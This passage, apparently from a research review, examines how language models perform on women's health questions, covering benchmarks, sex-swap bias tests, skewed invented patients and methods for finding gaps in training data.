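Models also miss emergencies outside women's health. A study in *Nature Medicine* tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on cases from 21 clinical domains, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The Eve Appeal's *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms* (2026) says the service missed potentially life-threatening emergencies in more than half of the scenarios.

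### Cancer symptoms and other patients' questions

The Eve Appeal, a British charity for gynaecological cancers, also tested ChatGPT. Its staff posed as patients in 25 scenarios. When they described bloating that had lasted more than three weeks, a leading symptom of ovarian cancer, ChatGPT recommended seeing a doctor but did not mention the cancer. It focused on diet and irritable bowel syndrome, even after being told that the patient had changed her diet and the bloating was getting worse. It also failed to mention vulval cancer when the patient had itching that was worse at night and had not improved with over-the-counter medicines.

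The charity did not say how many of the 25 scenarios ChatGPT got wrong, so the test gives no error rate. It also doesn't show whether ChatGPT lacked the facts or failed to recall them, as models often did with Calderon and colleagues' reversed questions. The testers could have checked by asking ChatGPT for the symptoms of ovarian cancer. If it had listed bloating, the problem would have been recall or judgement.

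ChatGPT also said that women aged 25 to 49 in England are invited for cervical screening every three years, although the interval changed to five years in 2025. It probably made this mistake because more web pages still give the old interval than the new one. This problem can affect any medical advice that changes, however well researched the subject is.

These errors matter because some women act on what a chatbot tells them. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British women for the charity, 9% of those who had had gynaecological problems had asked AI for advice. Of these, 24% felt reassured that they did not need to worry, and 28% felt encouraged to see a doctor. The survey did not establish how many of the reassured women were ill.

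Models have done better in several smaller tests. Safwan and colleagues asked models about functional hypothalamic amenorrhoea, in which periods stop because of stress, weight loss or heavy exercise. Three specialists marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. Of 11 patient questions, ChatGPT 4.0 answered nine accurately, while ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini each answered eight. *Understanding AI’s Role in Endometriosis Patient Education* describes a study in which 67.5% of ChatGPT's answers to 40 questions based on European guidelines were completely correct.

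Yates, Mathew and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 300 exam questions in *Performance of Large Language Models on Board-Style Obstetrics and Gynecology Questions*. Claude 3.5 answered 76% correctly, ChatGPT-4 answered 70% and Llama 3.1 answered 67%. American trainees in the specialty averaged 66% on a different exam. The models were weakest on urogynaecology and pelvic reconstructive surgery, at 59–69%, and strongest on office care, at 84–86%. The weak results could reflect a smaller literature on those topics, but Yates and colleagues did not count publications, and the surgical questions may have been harder.

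Many of these studies used models that were already old. *Evaluation of the accuracy and readability of large language model responses* (2025), a test with 35 questions on menopause and hormone therapy, appeared in December 2025 and included ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0, although GPT-5 had been available since August. Anatomy has received even less attention. *Comparative evaluation of AI language models in educating patients* comes closest to testing it, with 12 questions on women's sexual health, including orgasm and pelvic pain. Its questions came from common patient concerns, not from a list of facts that textbooks omit.

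### Tropical diseases as a comparison

Tropical diseases are a useful comparison because they mainly affect poor countries, which may be underrepresented in training data. For *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) wrote 52 patient descriptions covering 50 tropical and infectious diseases. Google's general model Gemini Ultra diagnosed 61.5% correctly, and its medical model MedLM diagnosed 47.9%. Scores on questions from the US medical licensing exam were around 90%.

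Asiedu and colleagues attribute the difference to the diseases being unfamiliar. But the US exam is multiple choice, while the models had the harder task of naming a single disease without options. Human specialists also found the questions difficult. Gemini scored higher than the combined total of the five best experts, although at least one of the five often knew the answer when Gemini did not. The experts could not look anything up, which they could do in practice.

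Neglect alone doesn't explain the results for individual diseases. Gemini did well on yaws and trachoma, which mainly affect poor communities but have distinctive symptoms. It did badly on tuberculosis, one of the most studied infectious diseases, because its symptoms resemble those of many other illnesses. It also usually mistook hepatitis E for hepatitis A, as many of the experts did. A test of neglected subjects therefore has to allow for how easily a condition can be confused with others.

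*Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) describes a later version of the test, which used Gemini 1.5. Scores were again lower than on US exam questions, but they improved when the prompt included one solved example for each of the 50 diseases. Asiedu concludes that deliberate tuning can close the gap, but the test cases were variations on those same examples. The prompt in effect gave the model a list of possible answers, so the improvement does not show how the model would do on a disease not on the list.

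By contrast, *Beyond English benchmarks* (Souza, Melo and colleagues, 2026) found that models did well on diseases often seen as neglected. The study tested four models, including Google's medical model MedGemma, on real cases from 28 Brazilian journals, and they diagnosed diseases endemic to Brazil more accurately than the cases as a whole. Souza and colleagues conclude that training data covers tropical diseases adequately. The medical test results included in the cases may also explain the difference, because a laboratory result can identify an infection more directly than it can identify many other illnesses. In addition, about a third of the 219 tropical cases were tuberculosis, which is well researched.

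Souza and colleagues presented each case in both Portuguese and English, and this design is the most useful part of the Brazilian study for research on women. The models were 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points more accurate at naming the diagnosis in English. The medical details were the same in both languages, so harder cases can't explain the difference. On the other tasks, such as planning treatment, the difference mostly disappeared. HerHealthEval also matched its cases across languages, but it did not match questions about women with questions about men.

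### The missing comparison with men's health

A high error rate on questions about women doesn't show that models know less about women than about men, because chatbots also do badly on general health questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots in February 2025 on subjects that attract misinformation. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, 49.6% of the answers were problematic. This figure can't be compared with the Lumos AI results because the questions and marking were too different.

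Researchers could start with pairs of similar questions, for example on vulval and penile cancer, female sterilisation and vasectomy, or hormone treatment for women and for men. The same clinicians should mark both sets. Researchers could check that the questions are equally difficult by having doctors answer them with the relevant papers in front of them. They should not choose questions because a model had failed them.

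Even if models did worse on the questions about women, the research record might not be the reason. To test that, researchers would also have to count the documents that state each answer. Suppose they asked 100 questions about women and 100 about men, with these results:

| Documents that state the answer | Questions about women | Correct | Questions about men | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 60 | 40% | 20 | 40% |
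| 50 or more | 40 | 80% | 80 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 56% | 100 | 72% |

In this hypothetical case, the model does equally well on questions about women and men when the amount of text is similar. Its overall score is lower for women entirely because more of the questions about them have few documents, as expected under the inheritance argument. If it had scored lower for women in both of the first two rows, something else, such as refusals or stereotypes, would have to be part of the explanation.

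None of the tests described here has either part of this design. The two women's health benchmarks contain no matching questions about men, and neither relates its scores to the number of publications. Asiedu and colleagues compared common diseases with less common ones but did not count publications. *Predictable Confabulations* related the size of a literature to what models recalled, but it tested scholarly references instead of medical advice.

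Tests of models on men's health exist, but they can't serve as a direct comparison for a women's health benchmark. For example, Albaz, Erbatu and colleagues, in *Can ChatGPT-5 educate the public about vasectomy?*, took common questions from Google Trends and had experts rate the answers. Any difference between their results and those of a women's health benchmark could be due to the questions, the model or the raters.

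Testing for the male default requires a different kind of pair of questions, in which the correct answer depends on sex. Researchers could ask a model for the first sign of Tarn disease in men and then in women. A model that had learned the male default would get only the first question right, although it would pass a sex-swap test.

Developers of large medical benchmarks could publish separate scores for existing questions about women and men, which would allow a rough comparison. Cecula points out in *Are we evaluating LLMs properly, especially for women’s health?* that even sophisticated evaluations often do not report performance by sex.

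## Experiments that change only the patient's sex

In a sex-swap test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, changing only the patient's sex, so that the questions about women and men are equally hard. In a related test, they ask a model to invent patients with a particular disease, then compare the share of women among them with the share among real patients. Both tests are better at revealing stereotypes than gaps in a model's knowledge.

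It is hard to change a patient's sex in a case without changing other medical facts. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models with physicians at judging how urgently patients need care, used a language model to edit each case. Its instructions were to change "52-year-old male" to "52-year-old female" and "28F" in a Reddit post to "28M", to exchange words such as "mother" and "father", and to leave the other medical content alone. Applied literally to a family history, the instruction to exchange "mother" and "father" would turn a mother with breast cancer into a father with breast cancer, which is much rarer and has different medical implications.

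### Invented patients

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, tested GPT-4 on several tasks, including writing patient cases for medical students. The model exaggerated real differences. In the cases it wrote, 97% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis were women, compared with about 66% in reality, according to *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025).

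Krieger and colleagues adapted the same prompts for 15 cardiovascular conditions and had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each generate 1,000 patients per condition. GPT-4o made 93% of its heart-attack patients male, compared with about 61% in American data. The older GPT-4 generated too many men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o generated too many men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and too many women in the other four, by 17 points.

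Models that reason at length before answering have not clearly done better. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions. The share of women was too low by a median of 27 percentage points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1. The share was off by more than 20 points in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4 in the earlier study. Both models exaggerated whichever sex was in the majority, so for some conditions they wrote too many cases with female patients.

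A skewed set of patients doesn't prove that a model has the wrong figures. Docking and colleagues suggest that models may describe a typical patient each time instead of producing a representative sample. Most heart-attack patients are men, so a model that always described the most typical patient would produce only men, even if it could give the real percentage when asked. This explains less well why GPT-4 made 88% of its patients with high blood pressure and 90% of those with heart failure male, since both conditions affect women and men about equally. Those results look more like defaulting to male patients.

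In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper and colleagues removed the patient's sex from 50 cases and made four models guess it. All four called every cardiology patient male and every rheumatology patient female. However, the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so the result for any one specialty usually depends on one or two cases. The models also made many of the guesses only because they had to. When they could decline, ChatGPT always did, and the other three declined 58–84% of the time.

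### Diagnoses in swapped hospital notes

Krieger and colleagues also changed only the patient's sex in the real notes of 50 heart patients. GPT-4o listed the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times for each version of each note, and the team compared how high it ranked the patient's actual diagnosis. The ranking differed significantly for 11 of the 50 notes. GPT-4o ranked the actual diagnosis lower for the woman in eight of these and higher in three.

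In the table, a lower rank is better. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if changing the patient's sex had no effect. STEMI and NSTEMI are two types of heart attack.

| Actual diagnosis | Average rank, woman | Average rank, man | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 9.11 | 6.23 | 2.88 | < 0.000000001 |
| Atrial flutter | 10.61 | 8.88 | 1.73 | < 0.0001 |
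| Carotid artery disease | 5.66 | 4.14 | 1.51 | < 0.01 |
| STEMI | 2.75 | 2.02 | 0.73 | 0.049 |
| Cardiomyopathy | 10.87 | 10.35 | 0.52 | 0.031 |
| NSTEMI | 10.91 | 10.47 | 0.44 | 0.029 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.20 | < 0.01 |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.06 | 3.03 | 0.04 | < 0.01 |
| Pulmonary embolism, patient A | 1.42 | 1.98 | −0.56 | < 0.000000001 |
| Pulmonary embolism, patient B | 10.04 | 10.52 | −0.48 | < 0.01 |
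| Deep vein thrombosis | 1.02 | 1.43 | −0.41 | < 0.00001 |

With 100 answers per version, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. GPT-4o nearly always ranked atrial fibrillation first for both the woman and the man. The average ranks for NSTEMI and cardiomyopathy were above ten for both sexes, which means the model usually left these diagnoses off its ten-item list. The abstract lists coronary artery disease as a key condition that the model diagnosed less accurately in women, but the difference was only 0.04 of a place. The confidence interval printed for that difference, 0.86 to 0.89, doesn't contain 0.04. It is probably missing a minus sign, and with one it would include zero.

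The difference is largest for the aneurysm, but it is also several times more common in men. A careful doctor might also rank it lower for a woman, which would be reasonable on average even though it would be wrong for this patient.

The eight-to-three split is weak evidence of a general bias against women. If each of the 11 differences had been equally likely to favour either sex, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on standardised teaching cases instead of hospital notes and found no consistent difference in its diagnostic accuracy by gender.

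In four of the 11 affected notes, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman, by between 0.45 and 1.58 places. Krieger and colleagues describe these women as misdiagnosed with anxiety instead of their heart condition, which overstates at least one case. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, anxiety had an average rank of 6.48, far below the correct diagnosis at 1.25. The atrial flutter case is more worrying, because anxiety ranked above the correct diagnosis for the woman, at 5.73 against 10.61. But it did for the man too, at 6.38 against 8.88. The team did not compare anxiety rankings in the other 39 notes, and it calls the effects modest.

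### Separating sex from noise

Tsintsiper and colleagues also compared diagnoses for male and female versions of their 50 cases. They chose cases in which, according to medical guidelines, the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They asked each model for five diagnoses ten times per version, then merged the ten lists into one. At a medium randomness setting, the merged lists for the male and female versions contained different diagnoses in 58–78% of cases, depending on the model.

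A pair of lists counts as different in these percentages even if the two share four of their five diagnoses. The published overlap scores imply that lists that differed usually shared three or four. The team did not check the lists for accuracy, so the differences don't show that either sex got worse advice.

A more serious problem is that *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* reports no baseline. The researchers could have merged each of two sets of ten lists for the same man and counted how often the merged lists differed. Without this comparison, readers can't tell how much of the 58–78% is due to sex. Some of it is probably noise, because ChatGPT's figure rose from 62% at the lowest randomness setting to 90% at the highest.

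Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much a baseline can matter. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a difference of about seven questions.

They then repeated part of an earlier study that had concluded that patients' gender influenced models' advice on whether to seek care. They compared each gender swap with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the words, and found no significant effect of gender in either of two Llama models. Running the same prompt repeatedly was not a sufficient control. Fourteen effects, including effects of writing style, exceeded the models' ordinary randomness, but 12 of them disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases. Krieger and colleagues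 ran each note 100 times, which accounts for randomness but not for sensitivity to wording.

Yang and colleagues may have missed a real effect, because they had only 100 medical cases for this part and a paraphrase can accidentally change a case's meaning. Their method did find a small effect in a larger, non-medical sample of 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, where changing the gender made one model slightly more likely to call a woman a nurse.

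In *EQUITRIAGE*, the largest of these swap tests, Young and Matthews (2026) made 9,346 pairs of cases from real emergency department records. They gave each patient an invented first name and had five models rate the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. The two versions in each pair differed in both name and stated gender. In another condition, they removed the name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions identical.

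| Model | Rating changed after swap | Rating changed with name, age and gender removed | Times the woman's rating was less urgent for each time the man's was (after swap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

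Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender. To estimate noise, they ran the same 500 cases through Gemini twice, and its rating changed in only 0.4% of them. They did not do this for the other models. The middle column suggests that DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron are much less stable, because they changed their ratings about as often, or more often, when the two versions contained no information about gender. Those two versions were identical, so removing the patient's age can't explain why their ratings differed, although it may have made some cases harder to rate.

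The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number, because random changes should favour women and men equally. DeepSeek changed its rating in about 1,120 pairs (12%) and gave the woman the less urgent rating in roughly 765 of them. When Young and Matthews replaced a patient's name with another of the same gender and race, DeepSeek's rating changed almost as often (9.9%), but the changes were evenly balanced. DeepSeek therefore seems to disadvantage women, but the net effect is about 4% of all pairs, much less than the 12% that changed.

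Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed research up to July 2024 and found that 15 of 16 studies of gender reported some bias. They warn that researchers are less likely to publish negative results. Several of the 16 had little to do with diagnosis, including studies of recommendation letters and of the adjectives that Spanish models use.

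### Where a model stores the patient's gender

Researchers can also change how a model represents a patient's gender without editing the text, which avoids the problem of wording. Ahsan and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. The team recorded a middle layer's activations for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male". They then had the model write about a patient with multiple sclerosis and inserted the recorded activations at the same layer as it processed the disease's name.

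OLMo normally wrote 94% of these patients as women. When the inserted activations were at least twice their original strength, it wrote all of them as men, and the rest of the text changed little. Activations recorded from "prostate cancer" had the same effect. They also changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries, so the model seems to use much the same internal signal for gender in medical and everyday text.

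The signal also affected medical judgements. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, removed the words that indicated gender, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. The answer was yes about 3.5 percentage points more often with the female signal than with the male one. Stating the gender in words produced almost the same difference, 3.6 points. Depression is more common in women, so a difference of this size is not necessarily a mistake. The experiment covered only one model, and others may store gender differently.

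### Two opposite errors

A model can treat women and men differently when it should treat them alike, and DeepSeek's urgency ratings for chest pain are a likely example. In 101 pairs of chest-pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman and the man differently even though they had the same symptoms, vital signs and medical history. It gave the woman the less urgent rating in 91 of these pairs and the man in 10. Young and Matthews did not establish which rating was correct in each pair, but a 91-to-10 split is hard to attribute to chance. If a hospital followed these ratings, some women might wait longer than men with the same recorded condition.

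The models' biases differ in part from those of doctors. Gemini's ratings disadvantaged women most among patients aged 65 and over, and not at all among those under 45. In hospitals, however, the largest known sex difference in deaths after a heart attack is among younger patients.

The opposite error is to treat women and men alike when they need different treatment. Suppose a doctor asks a model for the usual starting dose of zolpidem, a sleeping pill that women clear more slowly than men, for two patients who differ only in sex. If the model recommends the full dose for both, that would be a perfect result on a swap test, even though the woman would get twice the dose the FDA recommends for her.

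In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to avoid this error "difference awareness". They tested ten models with 16,000 questions, some about facts and others about values. One of their factual examples is that American law subjects only men to a military draft. They found that difference awareness is separate from other kinds of fairness, and that existing methods of reducing bias may make it worse. Training a model to give both sexes the same answer could therefore improve its chest-pain ratings but worsen its advice on zolpidem.

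A model that had never learned of any real sex difference would do perfectly on a swap test, provided that it had no stereotypes and its answers were stable. Let f(c, s) be its answer to case c for a patient of sex s. The test measures how often

f(c, woman) ≠ f(c, man)

If a model has learned nothing that depends on sex about any of the cases, it always gives the same answer to both versions, and the score is zero. In the following hypothetical test of 100 pairs, the patient's sex should change the answer in 20.

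| Model | Answers that changed, of 80 where sex is irrelevant | Answers that changed, of 20 where sex matters | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no sex differences | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Knows all 20 differences | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Knows none, but stereotypes | 20 | 0 | 20% |

The total makes the ignorant model look best, and it can't distinguish the well-informed model from the one that stereotypes.

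Researchers usually leave out cases in which sex matters, to avoid penalising well-informed models. Young and Matthews, for example, excluded pregnancy-related cases and conditions such as prostate and ovarian problems. This makes sense in a test for stereotypes, but it also removes cases that could have revealed gaps in a model's knowledge.

Researchers rely on existing medical knowledge to decide which cases to leave out. If doctors had studied Tarn disease only in men, they would probably classify sex as irrelevant to it. A model that then named vulvar pain as the woman's likely first symptom would be right, but the test would count the difference between its answers for the man and the woman as bias.

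### A swap test that could detect gaps

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) took a step towards such a test in *CLIMB* by separating cases in which changing the patient's sex should make no difference from cases in which it should. They changed the recorded sex of 199 real male patients to female. About 24% of them had at least one diagnosis that only one sex can have, which the models should have stopped suggesting when it no longer fitted. The team found no statistically significant effects.

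The same study also measured whether models associated more than 3,000 female-only and 529 male-only diagnoses with names of the right sex. Llama 3 8B chose correctly for 80% of the female-only diagnoses but only 3% of the male-only ones. A model that favoured women's names regardless of the disease would produce a similar pattern, so the low score doesn't show that Llama treated prostate cancer as a disease women can have. Diagnoses that depend on having a particular organ are also an easy test. Questions about sex differences in doses, symptoms and test thresholds would better measure what a model has learned about women.

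A stronger test would have five steps:

1. Collect facts for which studies give separate results for women and men, including some with a clear difference and some with good evidence of none.
2. Write a female and a male version of a case for each fact, and decide the correct answer to each version in advance.
3. Run each version many times, and do the same with paraphrases that change a similar number of words.
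4. Mark each answer against the correct answer for that patient, instead of checking whether the two answers match.
5. If a model gives the man's answer to both versions, ask it directly whether the fact differs by sex.

For zolpidem, the results might mean the following:

| Dose for the man | Dose for the woman | Asked directly whether the dose differs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Half | Yes | The model has learned the difference and applies it |
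| Full | Full | Yes | It has learned the difference but does not apply it |
| Full | Full | No | It has a gap or has absorbed a male default |
| Half | Half | Yes or no | It may recommend low doses to everyone |

The direct question is necessary because identical answers do not always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models often default to equal treatment when they have to spot a difference and act on it in one step. In its experiments, having models identify any relevant differences between groups before making a decision significantly improved results for ten models on four benchmarks.

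A direct question can also bias the answer by suggesting that the questioner expects a difference. The facts with no sex difference guard against this, because a model that always answers yes will get them wrong. The test would also need many more facts than the 50 cases in the studies by Krieger and Tsintsiper. With 200 facts that differ by sex, a model's accuracy for women would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The test could still cover only differences that researchers have already measured.

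## Ways to find gaps that nobody has listed

Benchmarks and sex-swap tests only check facts that somebody thought to include, a problem *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes as availability bias. Other methods can reveal gaps that nobody anticipated, but each method's starting point limits what it can find.

| Method | Starts from | Produces | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting documents | A list of conditions and a measure of their importance | Conditions with unusually little text | Conditions whose importance nobody has measured |
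| Matching questions | Pairs of male and female organs or treatments | Questions that a model answers well for one sex only | Subjects with no counterpart, such as menstruation |
| Automated search | An encyclopedia | Topics on which a model makes many errors | Facts that the encyclopedia lacks |
| Extraction | One subject, which leads to others | A database of a model's statements | Knowledge that the prompts don't bring out |
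| Asking people | Patients and clinicians | Questions without a good answer | Differences that nobody has noticed |

### Counting documents against an outside measure

The simplest method is to count the documents about each condition in a corpus and divide that count by a measure of how much the condition matters, such as disease burden (the years of healthy life lost to illness and early death). Conditions with very few documents relative to their burden are candidate gaps.

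Search tools make the counting fairly easy if the corpus is open. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built one for ten corpora with more than 35 terabytes of text. It can find documents that contain a combination of words, such as those that mention both heart attacks and women. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, and put a search page online. Counting how often a short phrase appears takes less than half a second.

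Raw counts can be too low or too high. Xu and colleagues' tool matches exact strings, so a search for "vulvodynia" misses the capitalized "Vulvodynia", misspellings, and patients' own descriptions of the pain. Duplicates add to the count but give a model no new wording to learn from, and Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were copies.

A disease can also have many documents overall but few that describe its symptoms in women. Suppose women and men each lose 10,000 years of healthy life to Tarn disease. Its 4,060 documents amount to about 200 for every 1,000 years lost, which may look adequate. But only 60 of them mention the first symptom that women get, or six for every 1,000 years that women lose. A researcher who had never heard of that symptom could still look for the gap by comparing how often the disease appears with "in women" and "in men", then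 reading some of the documents.

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) used real hospital notes as their outside measure. They chose 100 medical shorthand terms from the notes and estimated how many documents in open corpora used each one in its medical sense. Because a term like "CA" can mean cancer or California, they had GPT-4o read up to 500 matching documents per term, then applied the share that used the medical meaning to the total number of matches.

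| Shorthand | Meaning | Estimated documents in the Dolma corpus | Uses in the hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GynHx | Gynaecological history | 8 | 2,452 |
| AVSS | No fever, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| AFIB | Atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 204,479 | 1,824 |

"GynHx" was just as rare in the other two corpora, with one document in C4 and two in RedPajama. "AVSS", which has nothing to do with sex, appears in even fewer documents with the meaning it has in the notes. Both terms are probably rare because doctors seldom use such shorthand outside patient records, rather than because of neglect of women. The comparison did find a gap between the corpora and hospital language, and the models did better on terms that appeared more often. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data is secret, explained 96% of the terms correctly. A low count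 in an open corpus is therefore a reason to test a commercial model, but it doesn't show that the model has a gap.

The outside measure can have gaps of its own. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for different groups in the Pile, an open corpus. Men were mentioned most often for 59 of them. The researchers wanted to compare the counts with how common each disease was in each group, but found usable official American figures for only 15. For the other 74, they had no firm basis for saying whether the corpus was skewed. Similarly, if doctors often fail to diagnose a condition, its measured burden may be too low, and a small number of documents will then look sufficient.

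These counts were also a poor guide to the models' behavior. Chen and colleagues tested models trained only on the Pile and found that the larger ones matched its balance of men and women less closely. Kandpal and colleagues linked accuracy on trivia questions to the number of documents that state a particular fact, but counting words near a disease is a much cruder measure.

Counting can reveal a gap that researchers weren't mainly looking for. Hansen and colleagues compared mentions of diseases with real cases and found that words for Hispanic people appeared too rarely near the names of almost all diseases, especially tuberculosis.

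### Asking matching questions about women and men

Many female organs have a male counterpart. The clitoris and the penis develop from the same tissue in the embryo, as do the ovaries and the testicles. A researcher can take questions that medicine has answered for one and ask them about the other:

1. List pairs of organs, operations and treatments, such as female sterilisation and vasectomy.
2. Collect questions from textbooks about the male member of each pair, such as its normal size range, its nerve supply and the effects of surgery on sensation.
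3. Ask a model every question about both members, several times and in different words.
4. Compare the answers for length, precision and errors.
5. Where the model does well only on the male question, search the literature to find out whether anyone has answered the female one.

Ten pairs and 40 questions give 400 comparisons, most of which nobody would have thought of individually. The last step separates gaps in the model from gaps in the research record. For example, if a model in 2025 could describe the nerves inside the penis but not those inside the clitoral glans, the gap would have been in the record, because nobody had yet mapped the nerves inside the clitoral glans in three dimensions.

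Length is the weakest of the three comparisons, because a model can pad an answer without adding facts. Precision can also mislead. The old figure of 8,000 nerve endings in the clitoris sounds more precise than a range based on the two small human counts, but the range is a much better answer. Errors are the most useful measure but take the most work to check.

Some differences will arise by chance. If a model did better on the male question in 60 pairs and on the female question in 20, the imbalance would suggest a general problem, but any one of the 60 could still be a fluke. Researchers should ask those questions again before concluding that any one pair shows a gap.

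The method can't find gaps in knowledge about pregnancy, menstruation or the menopause, which have no close male equivalent. It also misses subjects that researchers have neglected in both sexes. If all the questions come from books about men, the male body becomes the standard for what is worth knowing about women, much as it was when *Gray's Anatomy* described the clitoris by comparison with the penis. A second round starting from gynaecology textbooks would partly correct this, and might also reveal gaps in knowledge about men.

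### Letting software search for weak topics

Software can test far more topics than people can. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for topics on which other models did badly. Given a broad field such as history, GPT-4 proposed narrower topics, retrieved Wikipedia articles about them and wrote questions with answers. The tested model had to answer without the articles. GPT-4 then used the scores to propose new topics that it predicted would be harder.

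The search found weaknesses that would have been hard to guess. Gemini Pro was among the strongest models on existing history benchmarks but did worse than some much smaller models on the Permian extinction and on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

The main difficulty for neglected subjects is how the software selects topics worth testing. The user supplies a set of important topics, which *AutoBencher* suggests defining by Wikipedia page views. This would exclude a rarely visited page about Tarn disease before the search began. Replacing page views with disease burden would help.

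The scoring formula is also less suited to gaps that all models share. Among the topics that pass the importance filter, the software looks for the highest value of

novelty + β<sub>1</sub> × difficulty + β<sub>2</sub> × separability

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability measures how far apart the models' scores are, and novelty measures how much their ranking differs from what older benchmarks would predict. The two β values are the weights on separability and novelty. If every model scores 10% on the women's symptoms of Tarn disease, the topic scores very high on difficulty but zero on separability. A topic that only some models have failed to learn could rank above it. A developer looking for gaps inherited from the research record should probably search for difficulty alone.

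GPT-4 also tended to propose well-known topics, so the software needed feedback from earlier rounds. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* had the same problem with the newer GPT-5. About 82% of the questions GPT-5 wrote fell into the two easiest of seven tiers, whatever difficulty the prompt requested. Bojie Li therefore took most of the harder questions from outside databases.

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, avoided asking a model for topics at all. They searched 28.8 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia as follows:

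1. Pick 40 paragraphs from across Wikipedia's main categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about each, with rewordings, for a total of 25 per paragraph.
3. Mark the paragraphs on which the tested model gets more than half of the questions wrong.
4. Find other paragraphs with similar content, choose 40 of them, and repeat.
5. Stop following a line of search if it no longer leads to many errors.

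Twenty rounds used 20,000 questions and cost about $29 to $77 per model. When the tested model did not reason at length, most of that money went to writing the questions. On average, the tested models got 38% of the search's questions wrong, compared with 30% of the same number of AutoBencher questions. The search worked because errors cluster. When the team chose new paragraphs at random instead, the overall error rate barely rose.

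The paper also reports that its method found 40.7 times as many errors as an older method in which a model invents its own tests. That comparison is less meaningful because it counts failed tasks for one method and failed paragraphs for the other.

Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found that every answer was correct according to its paragraph, but they did not check whether the paragraph was right. If Wikipedia gave numb fingers as the first sign of Tarn disease in everyone, a model that gave the correct symptom for women would be marked wrong. If Wikipedia had no page on the disease, the search could never reach it. The method is therefore good at finding what a model has failed to learn from Wikipedia, but it can't find gaps in Wikipedia itself.

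A developer could run the same search on medical papers, clinical guidelines and transcripts of patient interviews. The starting paragraphs should include some on women's health, because a search that moves from one error to similar ones may never reach a subject unlike any it has already tested.

### Turning a model's knowledge into a database

Another approach is to have a model list every fact it can, then look for topics with few facts. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the procedure behind GPTKB, the largest attempt at such a list. The software prompts a model for facts about one subject, written as short statements such as "Paris – capital of – France". It then does the same for each person, place and thing named in the answers, and repeats this with the new answers. The first run started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. GPT-4o-mini produced 101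 million statements about 2.9 million subjects in 27 hours, at a cost of $3,500.

A later version of the knowledge base cost more than $14,000 and drew 100 million statements about 6.1 million subjects from GPT-4.1. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) sorted a random sample of 1,000 of these subjects by field. The humanities made up 60.0% of the sample, the arts 23.8% and health 0.0%.

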